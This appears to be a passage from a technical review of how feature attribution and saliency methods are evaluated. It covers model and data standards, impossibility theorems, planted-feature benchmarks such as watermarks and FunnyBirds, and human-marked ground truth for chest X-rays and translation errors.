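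Chen and colleagues support choosing by application with two experiments. For the model standard, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the average. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model the interventional value is the feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much replacing the feature with its average changes the output.

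Their experiment for the data standard is more informative. They took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of those 40 genes than the interventional one. The model was a Lasso, which tends to keep one of several correlated genes and drop the rest. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would not want to miss a gene only because the model kept a correlated one.

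Haufe and colleagues reply that users draw conclusions about the data even when a method describes only the model. A radiologist who sees a highlight on tissue unrelated to cancer may dismiss the model as wrong, though the model may be using that tissue to correct for something else. A scientist may take a highlighted gene for a discovery. Haufe and colleagues conclude that the statistical association property is necessary for diagnosing models, making discoveries and finding targets for intervention.

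That is convincing for discovery and for interventions in the world, which both need facts about the target, but it is too strong for some kinds of diagnosis. An engineer who asks what happens if the *X2* sensor fails and reads 0 needs to know that the output drops to −2, which a method with the property would not show. The defence of attribution methods works for this engineer, but not for a developer who advertises the same scores as a way for doctors to judge a diagnosis.

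### Whether the maps describe what the model learned

The defence also assumes that the maps describe the model. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience* with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one training set, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark over part of the image, so the watermark was a clue to the answer. In another, half of the photographs of each animal had the watermark. A third had no watermarks.

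The watermark changed what the models learned. Clark and colleagues measured performance as the probability that a model scores a random dog above a random cat. For models trained with the watermark as a clue, this probability was 0.92 on photographs like their training photographs, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. For models trained with the balanced watermark, it was 0.89 on both sets of photographs.

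If the maps reflected what the models had learned, they should have given the watermark much more importance for the models that relied on it. Clark and colleagues tested five versions of common methods, including Integrated Gradients and LRP. Whether the test photograph had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance given to that area, while the model's training set explained at most 3%. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which does not use the model.

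This is strong evidence against using such maps to find out what a model has learned, but weaker evidence that the maps are wrong under the model standard. The models trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean photographs and 0.87 on photographs with balanced watermarks, so the unfamiliar watermark apparently disturbed their outputs. A map that marks the watermark could therefore be partly right about the output for a watermarked photograph. A fair answer key would need to include how much the watermark changes each model's output, which one can measure by adding and removing it.

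### Several versions of the model standard

Even under the model standard, an explanation's grade can depend on which measure is used. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three established measures of faithfulness can disagree about which of two explanations is better. Sufficiency keeps only the highlighted parts of the input and measures how far the model's score drops, so a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness deletes the highlighted parts, so a large drop is good. Infidelity changes the input in many ways and measures the squared difference between the change in the model's score that the importance scores predict and the actual change.

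Suppose a model rates the review "great, not bad" as positive with a score of 0.9. One explanation highlights "great" and another highlights "not".

| Highlighted word | Score with only this word | Loss (sufficiency) | Score without this word | Loss (comprehensiveness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| not | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The word "great" is the better explanation by sufficiency, and the word "not" is better by comprehensiveness. Both measures are accurate, but sufficiency tests whether a word is enough for the prediction, while comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on it.

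Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to choices about which altered inputs to compare, which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They think the setting can justify some of these choices, giving credit as an example. In the United States, a lender who refuses a loan must tell the applicant the principal reasons. These must reflect the actual basis of the decision, so they cannot be graded only by what a loan officer would find sensible. One US bank has proposed comparing possible notices of a fixed length by the average Shapley contribution of their reasons. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the purpose and rules of the notice support some parts of that procedure but leave others open. The mathematical properties of the Shapley value do not settle the open parts, because they do not show that an applicant needs this kind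 of average.

### The impossibility theorems

A method that describes a model exactly may still be useless for answering a particular question about it. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, properties that the methods' developers usually present as strengths. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. It is *linear* if each feature's score for a sum of models is the sum of its scores for the individual models. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

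Two credit models that use income as their only feature show the problem. The baseline income is 20,000 and the applicant earns 60,000. In model A, the credit score rises steadily from 40 points at the baseline to 60 at the applicant's income. In model B, it rises from 40 at the baseline to 80 at an income of 40,000, then falls to 60 at 60,000 and keeps falling beyond that.

| | Model A | Model B |
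|---|---|---|
| Score at the baseline | 40 | 40 |
| Score for the applicant | 60 | 60 |
| Importance of income for any complete method | +20 | +20 |
| Effect of another 1,000 of income | +0.5 | −1 |

Completeness requires the importance of income to be 60 − 40 = 20 in both models. The applicant wants to know whether earning slightly more would help. It would in A but not in B, and nobody can work that out from the number 20. With several features, one can repeat this construction for each. If a model adds up a separate function of each feature, SHAP and Integrated Gradients score each feature by the difference between its function's value at the input and at the baseline.

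The argument requires a model class flexible enough to contain both A and B, and *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* says that neural networks easily satisfy its richness condition. The baseline must also lie outside the neighbourhood in question, so that the model's behaviour can change between the two.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test, in which a rule turns the importance scores into an answer, such as "the output rises" or "the output falls". Someone who ignores the scores and says "rises" 70% of the time will be right in 70% of the rising cases and 30% of the falling ones, which adds up to 100%. They prove that no rule based only on complete and linear scores can guarantee a total above 100%. This is because different models can produce the same scores, as the two credit models do, and any rule must then give the same answer for both.

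This is a worst-case result, so it does not mean that SHAP misleads people about most models, although Bilodeau and colleagues also report experiments in which the problem arises for neural networks on real data. It also does not make the +20 wrong, because income does account for the difference from the baseline. The theorem does not cover plain gradients, because they are not complete in general. Here they would correctly show that B's score is falling, but only for very small changes in income.

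*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticises the theorem as unsurprising, because a linear attribution could hardly describe a highly non-linear model. But the problem arises even in a slightly non-linear model, such as model B, which has only one bend. *Sum-of-Parts* also objects that Bilodeau and colleagues offer only negative results for standard attributions, without a clear way forward. Its own impossibility result concerns very simple functions of correlated features, and its remedy is to score groups of features together.

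According to Bilodeau and colleagues, understanding a black-box model "is not well defined without a concrete downstream task", such as determining how income affects the predicted probability of loan default or whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. Once the task is that specific, one can test the model directly, without using an attribution method. Running the credit model at an income of 61,000 gives 60.5 points for A and 59 for B, which answers the applicant's question with one extra evaluation. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such simple repeated evaluation can outperform SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

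These evaluations can supply the expected answer for grading an explanation. The task setter states the change in income, runs the model, and checks whether the explanation would have led the applicant to the same conclusion. The number of evaluations needed depends on how many features may change together. One feature with ten possible values needs ten evaluations, but five such features need 100,000 to cover every combination. A direct test also requires someone to have thought of the feature. If nobody has yet suspected the snow, a saliency map may still be useful for raising the suspicion, which the evaluations can then check.

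## Building test cases whose explanation is known

A task setter can rarely find out what an existing classifier relies on, but can train a new one that has to rely on a chosen cue. This cue is a planted feature, added to the data so that the right explanation is known. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, illustrate this with a set of X-rays for detecting cancer. Their procedure has five steps.

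1. Plant a feature that determines the label, for example by stamping a watermark on every image labelled "cancer" and on no others.
2. Remove rival cues. Tumours also predict the label, so toss a coin for each image's label before stamping the watermarks. Only the watermark then goes with the label.
3. Train the network on the altered images.
4. Verify that it relies on the watermark.
5. Ask for a saliency map and measure how much of its importance lies where the watermark can appear.

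The coin toss is the extreme case of a more general rule, in which each image keeps its old label with probability *r* and otherwise gets the opposite one. A network that ignores the watermark can then expect an accuracy of at most *r* or 1 − *r*, whichever is larger. If *r* is 0.8, a network that recognised every tumour but ignored the watermark would be right on only 80% of the images, so one that reaches 95% must be using the watermark, though it may be using the tumours as well. When *r* is 0.5, as in the coin toss, the tumours don't help predict the label, and only the watermark allows the network to do better than guessing. On 200 test images, a network that guessed would reach 95% less than once in 10⁴⁰ attempts.

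The expected explanation also has to cover images without a watermark. A network may classify an image as healthy because the corner is empty, and a saliency map that highlights the empty corner is then correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore grade the map for every image, whatever its class, against the joint effective region, which contains every area that any of the planted changes can affect.

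### What planted artefacts showed in 2021

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to tell apart pairs of similar bird species, with labels assigned at random. Each network's photographs contained one of five artefacts: a watermark, blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour or a stripe of noise. Seventy of the networks were more than 95% accurate, so they had to be using the artefact. Nearly all the importance in their saliency maps should therefore have fallen in the joint effective region.

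None of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its importance inside the region. But the region covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have scored about 40%. The other methods were gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image. The methods often marked a watermark better when it was present than when its absence was the clue. As a network became more accurate during training, it had to rely more on the artefact, but the share of importance inside the region rose clearly only for SHAP on watermarks.

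Zhou and colleagues argue that features outside the region cannot contribute to the high accuracy. This is too strong for some of their artefacts, such as a darkened centre, which a network could detect by comparing it with the edges of the photograph. The edges would then be a suppressor variable, because they help the network estimate how bright the centre should be. A map that gives them some importance may be right under the model standard. The objection hardly applies to the watermark, which a network can recognise without using the rest of the photograph.

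The design also works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. They tested attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to a network's summary of a text. Some researchers read these weights as importance scores. The networks were over 97% accurate, so they were using the articles. Yet over 11 training runs, the articles received an average of 10.3% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. Networks that first select a few words and then classify the review from those words alone did much better, identifying the articles almost perfectly in most settings. But when half of the articles were decoys unrelated to the label, these networks selected some of the decoys too.

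### Pasted objects and mosaics

*Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) reviews sixteen ways to build such test cases for images. In one, Yang and Kim paste an object, such as a dog, into a scene, such as a bedroom. Each picture has two labels, so researchers can train one network to name the object and another to name the scene. For the same picture, the first network's saliency map should mark the dog and the second's should mark the bedroom.

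Zhou and colleagues point out that a background with a dog-shaped hole still reveals that the object is a dog, so the expected explanation is less certain than it seems. A map that marks everything except the dog could be correct even for a network that names objects, because the network could be using the background around the dog's outline.

Mosaics require neither pasting nor new training. Arias-Duart and colleagues put four photographs in a grid, two from the class being explained and two from other classes, and measured the share of positive importance that fell on the first two. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) extended the test to negative importance, which should fall on the other two. For "Why a tabby cat?" in a grid of two cats and two sports cars, the positive importance should fall on the cats, and a random map would put about half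 of it there.

This answer key is correct only if the evidence for a class occurs only in photographs of that class. Fresz and colleagues tested this assumption by making one set of mosaics from tabby cats and sports cars, and another from Bernese mountain dogs and Greater Swiss mountain dogs, two similar-looking breeds. Scores were much lower for the dog mosaics. The saliency methods may not be at fault, because a coat pattern that counts as evidence for one breed also appears on the other, and a faithful map would mark it in all four photographs.

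Rao and colleagues fixed this by changing the network so that each output can use only one photograph in the grid. Any importance an explanation assigns to the other three is therefore certainly wrong. But the network being explained is then no longer the one people use.

Fresz and colleagues also acknowledge that a low mosaic score can result from either a poor saliency method or a poor network, so the network's accuracy has to be reported with it. High scores can also be misleading, because a method that marked a single pixel in the right photograph would get a perfect score but reveal little about the network.

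### Birds with removable parts

Watermarks and mosaics show which parts of an image a saliency map should highlight, but not how much importance each part should get. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces a dataset that can show both. Each picture contains a computer-generated bird with a beak, eyes, wings, feet and a tail attached to a neutral body. The 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings allow 2,592 combinations, and the dataset uses 50 of these, chosen at random, as its species. The viewpoint, lighting and background objects vary from picture to picture.

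To measure what the beak contributes, the software draws the same scene again without it, which avoids having to choose a neutral filling. But a bird without a beak could still confuse a network that had only seen complete birds, so Hesse and colleagues randomly removed parts from half of the training pictures. If the remaining parts fitted several species, the network learned to treat them all as equally valid. They also checked that pictures with every part removed could be classified no better than by guessing, which shows that the background does not give away the species.

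They then compared the importance a map gives to each part with the actual fall in the network's score when that part is removed. Their correctness score is 0.5 if the two rankings are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. The best of 24 combinations of network and explanation method scored 0.79, equivalent to an average rank correlation of 0.58. It used RISE, which hides random areas of the picture many times and records the network's score each time. Several combinations scored close to 0.5. Most methods were considerably better at finding the important parts than at ranking them, so users have more reason to trust the maps for identifying which parts matter than for identifying which matters most.

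### Importance as a fall in the score

In the 2026 framework that separates the model standard from the data standard, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use this kind of removal as the definition of importance:

*g_j = f(x) − f(x without part j)*

Here *x* is the input, *f* is the network's score and *g_j* is the importance of part *j*. Suppose a network gives a bird a score of 0.92 for its species. The score falls to 0.57 without the beak and to 0.90 without the wings.

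- Beak: 0.92 − 0.57 = 0.35
- Wings: 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02

In the expected map, every pixel of the beak gets 0.35 and every pixel of the wings gets 0.02. A saliency map that mainly marks the wings is wrong for this network.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues applied the formula to three kinds of data. They turned the FunnyBirds pictures into black-and-white silhouettes, which left 47 species because some differed only in colour. They made time series by tracing each silhouette's outline and recording each point's distance from a fixed centre. To remove a wing from a time series, they removed it from the picture and traced the outline again. The third dataset was a table with three numerical features, and they "removed" a feature by lowering its value by one step out of a hundred.

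They tested nine methods, though not all on every kind of data. DeepLIFT compares the activity inside the network with its activity for a baseline input. KernelSHAP is the common approximation of SHAP, and the two versions of T-SHAP apply Shapley values to stretches of a time series. LORE derives rules from similar cases. The table shows how much each method's importance scores overlapped with the expected ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

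| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP (window) | – | 0.424 | – |
| T-SHAP (ROI) | – | 0.386 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

On silhouettes, every method fell far short, and the ranking depended on the score used. LIME had the smallest overlap but came first on a second score, which measures how well a map separates important places from randomly chosen ones. It got 0.932, while gradients got 0.500, the chance level. LIME divides the picture into segments before scoring them, so it can easily leave out the empty background, but it highlighted the bird without singling out the parts that mattered. The scores also varied so much between pictures that,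 for the three methods with the highest overlap, the standard deviation was larger than the average. Their small lead is therefore weak evidence that they work better.

KernelSHAP's overlap of 0.007 on time series is the clearest failure. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that it failed because it treats every point in the series as a separate feature, although neighbouring points on an outline belong together. They also gave it only a small set of reference series to save computing time, so part of the failure may come from the settings. On silhouettes, they gave it 25 altered copies per picture, compared with 1,500 for LIME.

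The answer key for time series may also have a weakness, because removing a wing can change the length of the outline and so shift all the points that come after it. Using the same centre before and after the removal keeps the distances comparable but does not prevent this shift. Some of the fall in the network's score might therefore come from the shift rather than the missing wing.

The score of 0.980 for gradients on the table is close to guaranteed, because lowering a feature by 0.01 and recording the change in the output is a standard way of estimating a gradient. If the output falls from 0.900 to 0.895, the formula gives 0.005, and the gradient is about 0.005 / 0.01 = 0.5. The factor of 0.01 is the same for all three features, so their relative importance barely changes. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT instead explain the difference between the input and a baseline of zero. Their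 lower scores may show only that they measure something different, because "removing a feature" means something different for the table than for the birds.

### When either of two cues is enough

The formula needs a further decision when either of two cues is enough for a high score. Suppose a network gives a bird a score of 0.9 if it has a red beak, a striped tail or both, and 0.1 if it has neither. If a bird has both, removing either one leaves the score at 0.9 because the other is still there. The formula therefore gives both parts an importance of 0, even though they are the only parts the network used.

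Zhou and colleagues describe the same problem in deletion tests, where the first cue the test removes looks useless, whichever cue it is. A task setter can deal with this in several ways.

| Rule | Importance of the beak | Importance of the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one part at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Remove both parts together | 0.8 for the pair | 0.8 for the pair |
| Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Accept any sufficient set of parts | A map of the beak alone passes | A map of the tail alone passes |

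The Shapley value averages what the beak adds when it comes first, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and what it adds when the tail is already there, 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The result, 0.4, seems fair. It doesn't show how the cues work together, because the Shapley values would also be 0.4 each if the network needed both parts for its 0.9 and gave 0.1 otherwise. In that case, removing either part alone would lower the score by 0.8. These two drops add up to 1.6, even though removing both parts together lowers the score by only 0.8.

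The choice should depend on what the explanation will be used for. An engineer who wants to know whether the network would still work with the beak hidden should accept the zero, because it would. A developer who wants to stop the network from using either cue needs to know about both, so a map that shows only one should fail.

Redundant cues are common even in artificial data. FunnyBirds has only 50 species out of 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so a few parts are often enough to identify a species. In one test, Hesse and colleagues accept any sufficient set of parts and compare the map with the set it matches best. For their correctness score, however, they remove one part at a time, and they acknowledge that this assumes a simplified model in which each part works separately.

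Yalcin, Fan and Liu (2021), in *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification*, build a similar ambiguity into strings of symbols. For example, a string of eight digits is positive if some pair of digits, such as 00, occurs more than twice. In 11000000, the expected explanation is the six zeros. In 00000000, any three of the four pairs would be enough, but the procedure marks all eight digits as the expected explanation. A method that marked only three of the pairs would therefore lose points, even though those pairs are sufficient to make the string positive.

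When both the watermark and the original photograph help to predict the label, Zhou and colleagues use the Shapley value. Accuracy is 0.5 with no information, 1 with the watermark alone, and at most *r* with the original features alone. If *r* is 0.8, the watermark raises accuracy by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 when it is added first and by at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 when it is added second. The average is at least 0.35 out of a total gain of 0.5, so at least 70% of the importance should fall in the watermark's region. In general, the minimum share is 1.5 − *r*.

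Across 120 networks with different values of *r*, SHAP's share clearly fell as *r* rose for watermarks, but not for the other artefacts. Zhou and colleagues find this worrying, especially because SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values. But the two need not agree, because SHAP divides up the network's output for one photograph, while their calculation divides up its accuracy over many. For mixed cues like these, the expected explanation is a convention, so failing to match it is weaker evidence against a method than it is when the labels are random.

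### Checking that the network uses the planted feature

Many tests skip the verification step or treat high accuracy as enough. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, writes in its online survey of evaluation methods that the central assumption behind datasets with built-in explanations is that a model with accurate predictions must be using the intended reason. It adds that such datasets sometimes have more than one valid reason.

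A network that is accurate on a planted cue alone may have learned other cues too. Adebayo and colleagues placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that perfectly predicted the label. Their network was accurate on the backgrounds alone, so they concluded that a correct saliency map should mark only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was also accurate on the animals alone. The network had learned both cues, so a map that marked the dog could have been right.

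Comparing the planted answers with an existing method's explanations is another check, but a circular one. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) reports that its planted answers closely matched LIME's explanations, and takes this as proof that the answers are correct. An answer key validated by its agreement with LIME cannot be used to grade LIME, and is weak evidence about any other method that disagrees with it.

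Random labels provide a sounder check because they leave the network no other way to be accurate. A task setter who controls the planted feature can also check directly, by making pairs of images that differ only in that feature and measuring how much the output changes. In FunnyBirds and the formula of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, this comparison is the answer key. Accuracy then matters less, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use this point to defend a time-series classifier with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of only 0.63. The defence works under the model standard, since a bad classifier's mistakes also have causes, but it would not work for a planted watermark, because a network that is often wrong may be ignoring the watermark.

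Yalcin and colleagues found that LIME and SHAP gave more accurate explanations when the classifier was more accurate. The methods may work better on accurate classifiers, or the weaker classifiers may have relied on something other than the intended digits. In that case, the answer key was wrong and the explanations may have been right.

### From artificial to natural images

Even a verified answer key covers only the network and data it was made for. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023) object that tests on synthetic data offer limited guarantees for more realistic settings. Zhou and colleagues found that SHAP put more importance on a watermark when its lettering was larger, even though the networks had to rely on small lettering just as much. A method that passes with a bold watermark could therefore miss a faint one, and people most need help finding faint cues.

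Rankings of explanation methods do not carry over well even between networks trained on the same birds. On VGG16, Grad-CAM had the highest overall score of the methods Hesse and colleagues tested, at 0.86, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.85. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored only 0.69 and Integrated Gradients 0.81. The review of sixteen constructions also found no agreement on which methods work best. If the ranking changes with the network or the construction, there is little reason to expect it to hold for hospital X-rays.

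Hesse and colleagues compare their dataset, FunnyBirds, to a controlled laboratory experiment, which gives clear evidence by leaving out much of the real world. They also tried adding photographic backgrounds and textured bird parts, and report that this hardly changed the results because the networks learned to ignore the additions. This addresses the objection that the images look too simple, but not the more serious objection that the cues were still five separate parts that software could remove. They recommend using FunnyBirds alongside tests on natural images, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues likewise present their framework as a complement to evaluation in real applications.

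Zhou and colleagues suggest a practical use that places fewer demands on the artificial data. Before examining a real network, a developer should plant a known artefact in similar data, train a network that has to rely on it, and check that the chosen saliency method finds it. For example, an X-ray team worried about hospital timestamps could plant timestamps of several sizes in its own images. If the method misses them, the team has good reason not to use it, because the real task is harder. A method that finds them is worth trying on the real network, but it could still miss kinds of artefact that the team did not think to plant.

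## Using regions and words marked by people as the expected explanation

Planted features provide an expected explanation only for data that someone has altered or generated. For an ordinary X-ray or sentence, researchers often ask people to mark the parts that matter and use those marks as the expected explanation. The marks put the expert standard in a form that a program can use to score explanations.

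### From individual marks to one answer

DFKI's survey distinguishes two sources of human marks. Some researchers ask annotators to highlight the parts that justify a decision. Others reuse existing outlines or boxes, such as a box around a dog in an object detection dataset. Reusing the box saves annotation work, but its corners include some lawn, and nobody asked the annotator which parts of the dog identify its breed.

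For *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2021), annotators rated machine translations and highlighted the wrong words that explained each rating. Under the guidelines, they had to highlight all the words needed to justify the rating and no others. One Romanian sentence was translated into English as "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal". An editor's corrected version reads "On 20 August, the Serbian troops began pursuing the retreating Austrians".

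All three annotators highlighted "withdrawal", two highlighted "Austria" and "in", and one highlighted "20" and "August". The expected explanation depends on how the task setter merges these marks.

| Merging rule | Expected explanation |
|---|---|
| Union: at least one annotator | Austria, 20, August, in, withdrawal |
| Majority: at least two of the three | Austria, in, withdrawal |
| Intersection: all three | withdrawal |
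| Average | withdrawal 1; Austria and in 2/3; 20 and August 1/3 |

If a system picks out "Austria" and "withdrawal", it has found two of the five expected words under the union rule and two of the three under the majority rule. Under the intersection rule, it has found the only expected word, "withdrawal", but "Austria" counts as a mistake. The union suits tasks in which missing something is a serious problem, although one careless annotator can enlarge it. The intersection keeps only the words that every annotator marked, so adding annotators can shrink it but never enlarge it.

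Fomicheva and colleagues followed the majority of annotators. When the number of annotators was even, they gave more weight to those who usually agreed with the others. They also suggest that averaging the annotators' marks may show how serious an error is, since everyone should notice the worst ones. That is plausible for "withdrawal", but an annotator who marks the date may have read the guidelines differently.

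An easier way to get the expected explanation is to compare a translation with its corrected version and mark every word that doesn't match. In the example about Serbian troops, this method marks the whole sentence because the correction changes the word order. It marks 22% of the translated words in the Romanian test sentences, whereas direct highlighting marks 13%. For Estonian, the figures are 26% and 18%. A system could therefore get quite different grades on the same sentences, depending on the method.

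How closely annotators agree with one another limits the score that a task setter can reasonably demand. Suppose two radiologists each mark 100 pixels of an X-ray and have 60 of those pixels in common. Their overlap, the shared area divided by the total area they cover, is 60/140, or about 0.43. A saliency map identical to the first radiologist's marking would therefore score about 0.43 against the second's, and would fail if the pass mark were 0.8.

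A large, vague map can still agree with each expert better than the experts agree with each other, so human agreement is not a mathematical upper limit on a map's score. For example, a map that covers everything either radiologist marked has 140 pixels, 100 of which lie inside the second radiologist's outline. It scores 100/140 = 0.71 against that outline, and the same against the first.

### Radiologists' outlines on chest X-rays

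A benchmark published in 2022 compared saliency maps with outlines of ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, including an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, and support devices such as tubes. Two board-certified radiologists drew the outlines used as the expected explanation. Three other radiologists independently outlined the same findings, and the researchers scored their outlines against the first two radiologists' to get a human baseline. The researchers left out pneumonia, because it is a clinical diagnosis rather than something read off the image, and the label "no finding", because it has no region to outline.

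The researchers tested seven saliency methods on groups of 30 networks whose outputs they combined. Grad-CAM with DenseNet121 networks performed best. A heatmap has no edge to compare with an outline, so they gave each map a cut-off at the brightness that best separates its light pixels from its dark ones. A second cut-off, tuned on other images to give the greatest overlap, made no significant difference to the comparison with the radiologists.

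They used two scores, the overlap described above and the hit rate, which was the share of X-rays in which the map's brightest pixel fell inside the outline. For the hit rate, the second group of radiologists also picked the most representative point of each finding.

| Grad-CAM compared with the human benchmark | Overlap | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the ten findings | 24.0% worse | 29.4% worse |
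| Lung lesions, the largest gap | 76.2% worse | 65.9% worse |
| Findings on which Grad-CAM was significantly worse | 5 | 7 |
| Findings on which Grad-CAM was significantly better | 2 | 0 |

Without the second group of radiologists, the raw scores would be hard to interpret, because an overlap of 0.3 might be poor for a sharply bounded object but good for a hazy one. The comparison also shows a weakness in the answer key. For consolidation, an area of lung that has filled with fluid or other material, Grad-CAM's overlap with the answer key exceeded the second group's by 128.1%. An overlap cannot be more than 1, so the second group's overlap for this finding was at most 1/2.281, or about 0.44. Grad-CAM may have scored higher because its maps are large and vague, as in the example with 140 pixels. It did not score higher on the hit rate, which gives no credit for size.

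Coarse maps are a disadvantage when the finding is small. If the smallest patch a method can highlight covers 1,000 pixels and the lesion covers 250, the overlap cannot exceed 0.25, however well the network recognises lesions. The researchers found the pattern expected from coarse maps, with overlap rising by about 0.57 between the smallest and the largest findings and falling by about 0.43 between the least and the most elongated. When an X-ray had several separate areas of disease, the map often merged them into one.

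It is hard to tell from a saliency map's low score what caused it, as the results for support devices show. The networks detected these devices extremely well. Given a random pair of X-rays, one with a device and one without, they rated the one with the device higher about 97% of the time. But Grad-CAM's overlap was only 0.163, and its brightest pixel fell on the device in 35.5% of cases. The networks may have recognised the devices while Grad-CAM was too coarse to trace a thin tube, or they may have relied on something that tends to accompany a device. The researchers acknowledge that it is difficult to tell whether the model or the saliency method is at fault.

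The human benchmark does not settle this, because the radiologists knew which findings were present and had to show where, while the saliency method had to show what affected the networks' output. The researchers made the comparison fairer by scoring only X-rays that had both an expert outline and a map, so that missed diagnoses would not count against Grad-CAM. Even so, the benchmark measures how consistently experts locate disease, not how accurately anyone could describe the networks.

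Later medical work uses both stricter and looser versions of the expected region. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a mean overlap of 0.72 between Grad-CAM and radiologists' lesion outlines on 912 images, and a hit rate of 0.91. This is far better than the result for lung lesions on chest X-rays, but the scans, network and task all differ, so the saliency method may not be the reason.

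*Explainable AI for chest radiographs* audits a pneumonia detector, using the whole lung field as the expected region. The researchers take the union of lung outlines from two existing programs, and a physician inspects the result. This method can detect a network that relies on the edge of the film or a shoulder, but not one that relies on the wrong part of a lung. A random map would also put a good deal of its importance inside the lungs, because they fill much of the picture.

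In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps for correctly classified X-rays. They found that 95% corresponded completely or partly with the expected abnormality and 9% showed attention driven by artefacts, so at least four maps must have done both. A rule that accepts partial correspondence cannot exclude a network that uses both the abnormality and artefacts, which is one reason to report how much of a map falls outside the marked region as well as how much falls inside.

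### The words behind a poor translation

Eval4NLP 2021 was an open competition in quality estimation, the task of predicting how good a machine translation is without seeing a correct one. Each system had to score a translation and give every word a number, highest for the words most responsible for a low score. Fomicheva and colleagues treated finding the errors as a way of explaining the score.

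The annotators rated each translation from 1 to 100. Unless they considered it perfect, they also highlighted the wrong words and the words in the original that had caused the errors. Three people annotated each pair of sentences for Estonian–English and Romanian–English, and up to four for Russian–German and German–Chinese. The whole effort cost about 4,000 euros.

| | Estonian–English | Romanian–English | Russian–German | German–Chinese |
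|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,180 | 1,410 |
| Sentences with marked errors | 718 | 665 | 1,061 | 911 |
| Agreement on translated words (kappa) | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.42 to 0.67 with marks on the original sentences included. Fomicheva and colleagues consider this acceptable and note that an older scheme, in which experts also sort errors into detailed categories, reached only 0.25 to 0.34. The simpler task seems to have improved agreement, though the two ranges come from different texts and annotators.

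Six teams took part. Systems could learn from words labelled as right or wrong only in the unconstrained track, not in the constrained one. The organisers added three baselines: LIME applied to an existing quality estimator, SHAP applied to another, and random numbers. They compared the systems on three scores, all based on how the words were ranked. The table shows one of these scores, average precision, for the translated words. A score of 1 means that every marked word ranks above every unmarked one.

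| System | Estonian–English | Romanian–English | Russian–German | German–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICT-Kyoto | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| IST-Unbabel, unconstrained | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| CUNI-Prague, unconstrained | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| IST-Unbabel, constrained | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Gringham | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| CLIP-UMD | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
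| HeyTUDa | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| LIME baseline | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| SHAP baseline | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Random baseline | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

Because the organisers had fixed the words and the scores, they could rank systems that work in very different ways. IST-Unbabel's constrained system used its network's attention weights. HeyTUDa combined several feature attribution methods. Gringham matched words in the original with words in the translation and treated poorly matched words as likely errors. On Russian–German, the LIME baseline ranked the marked words worse than the random baseline did, although its sentence scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.50. As with the support devices, the fault could lie with LIME, or the estimator could be relying on something other than the errors.

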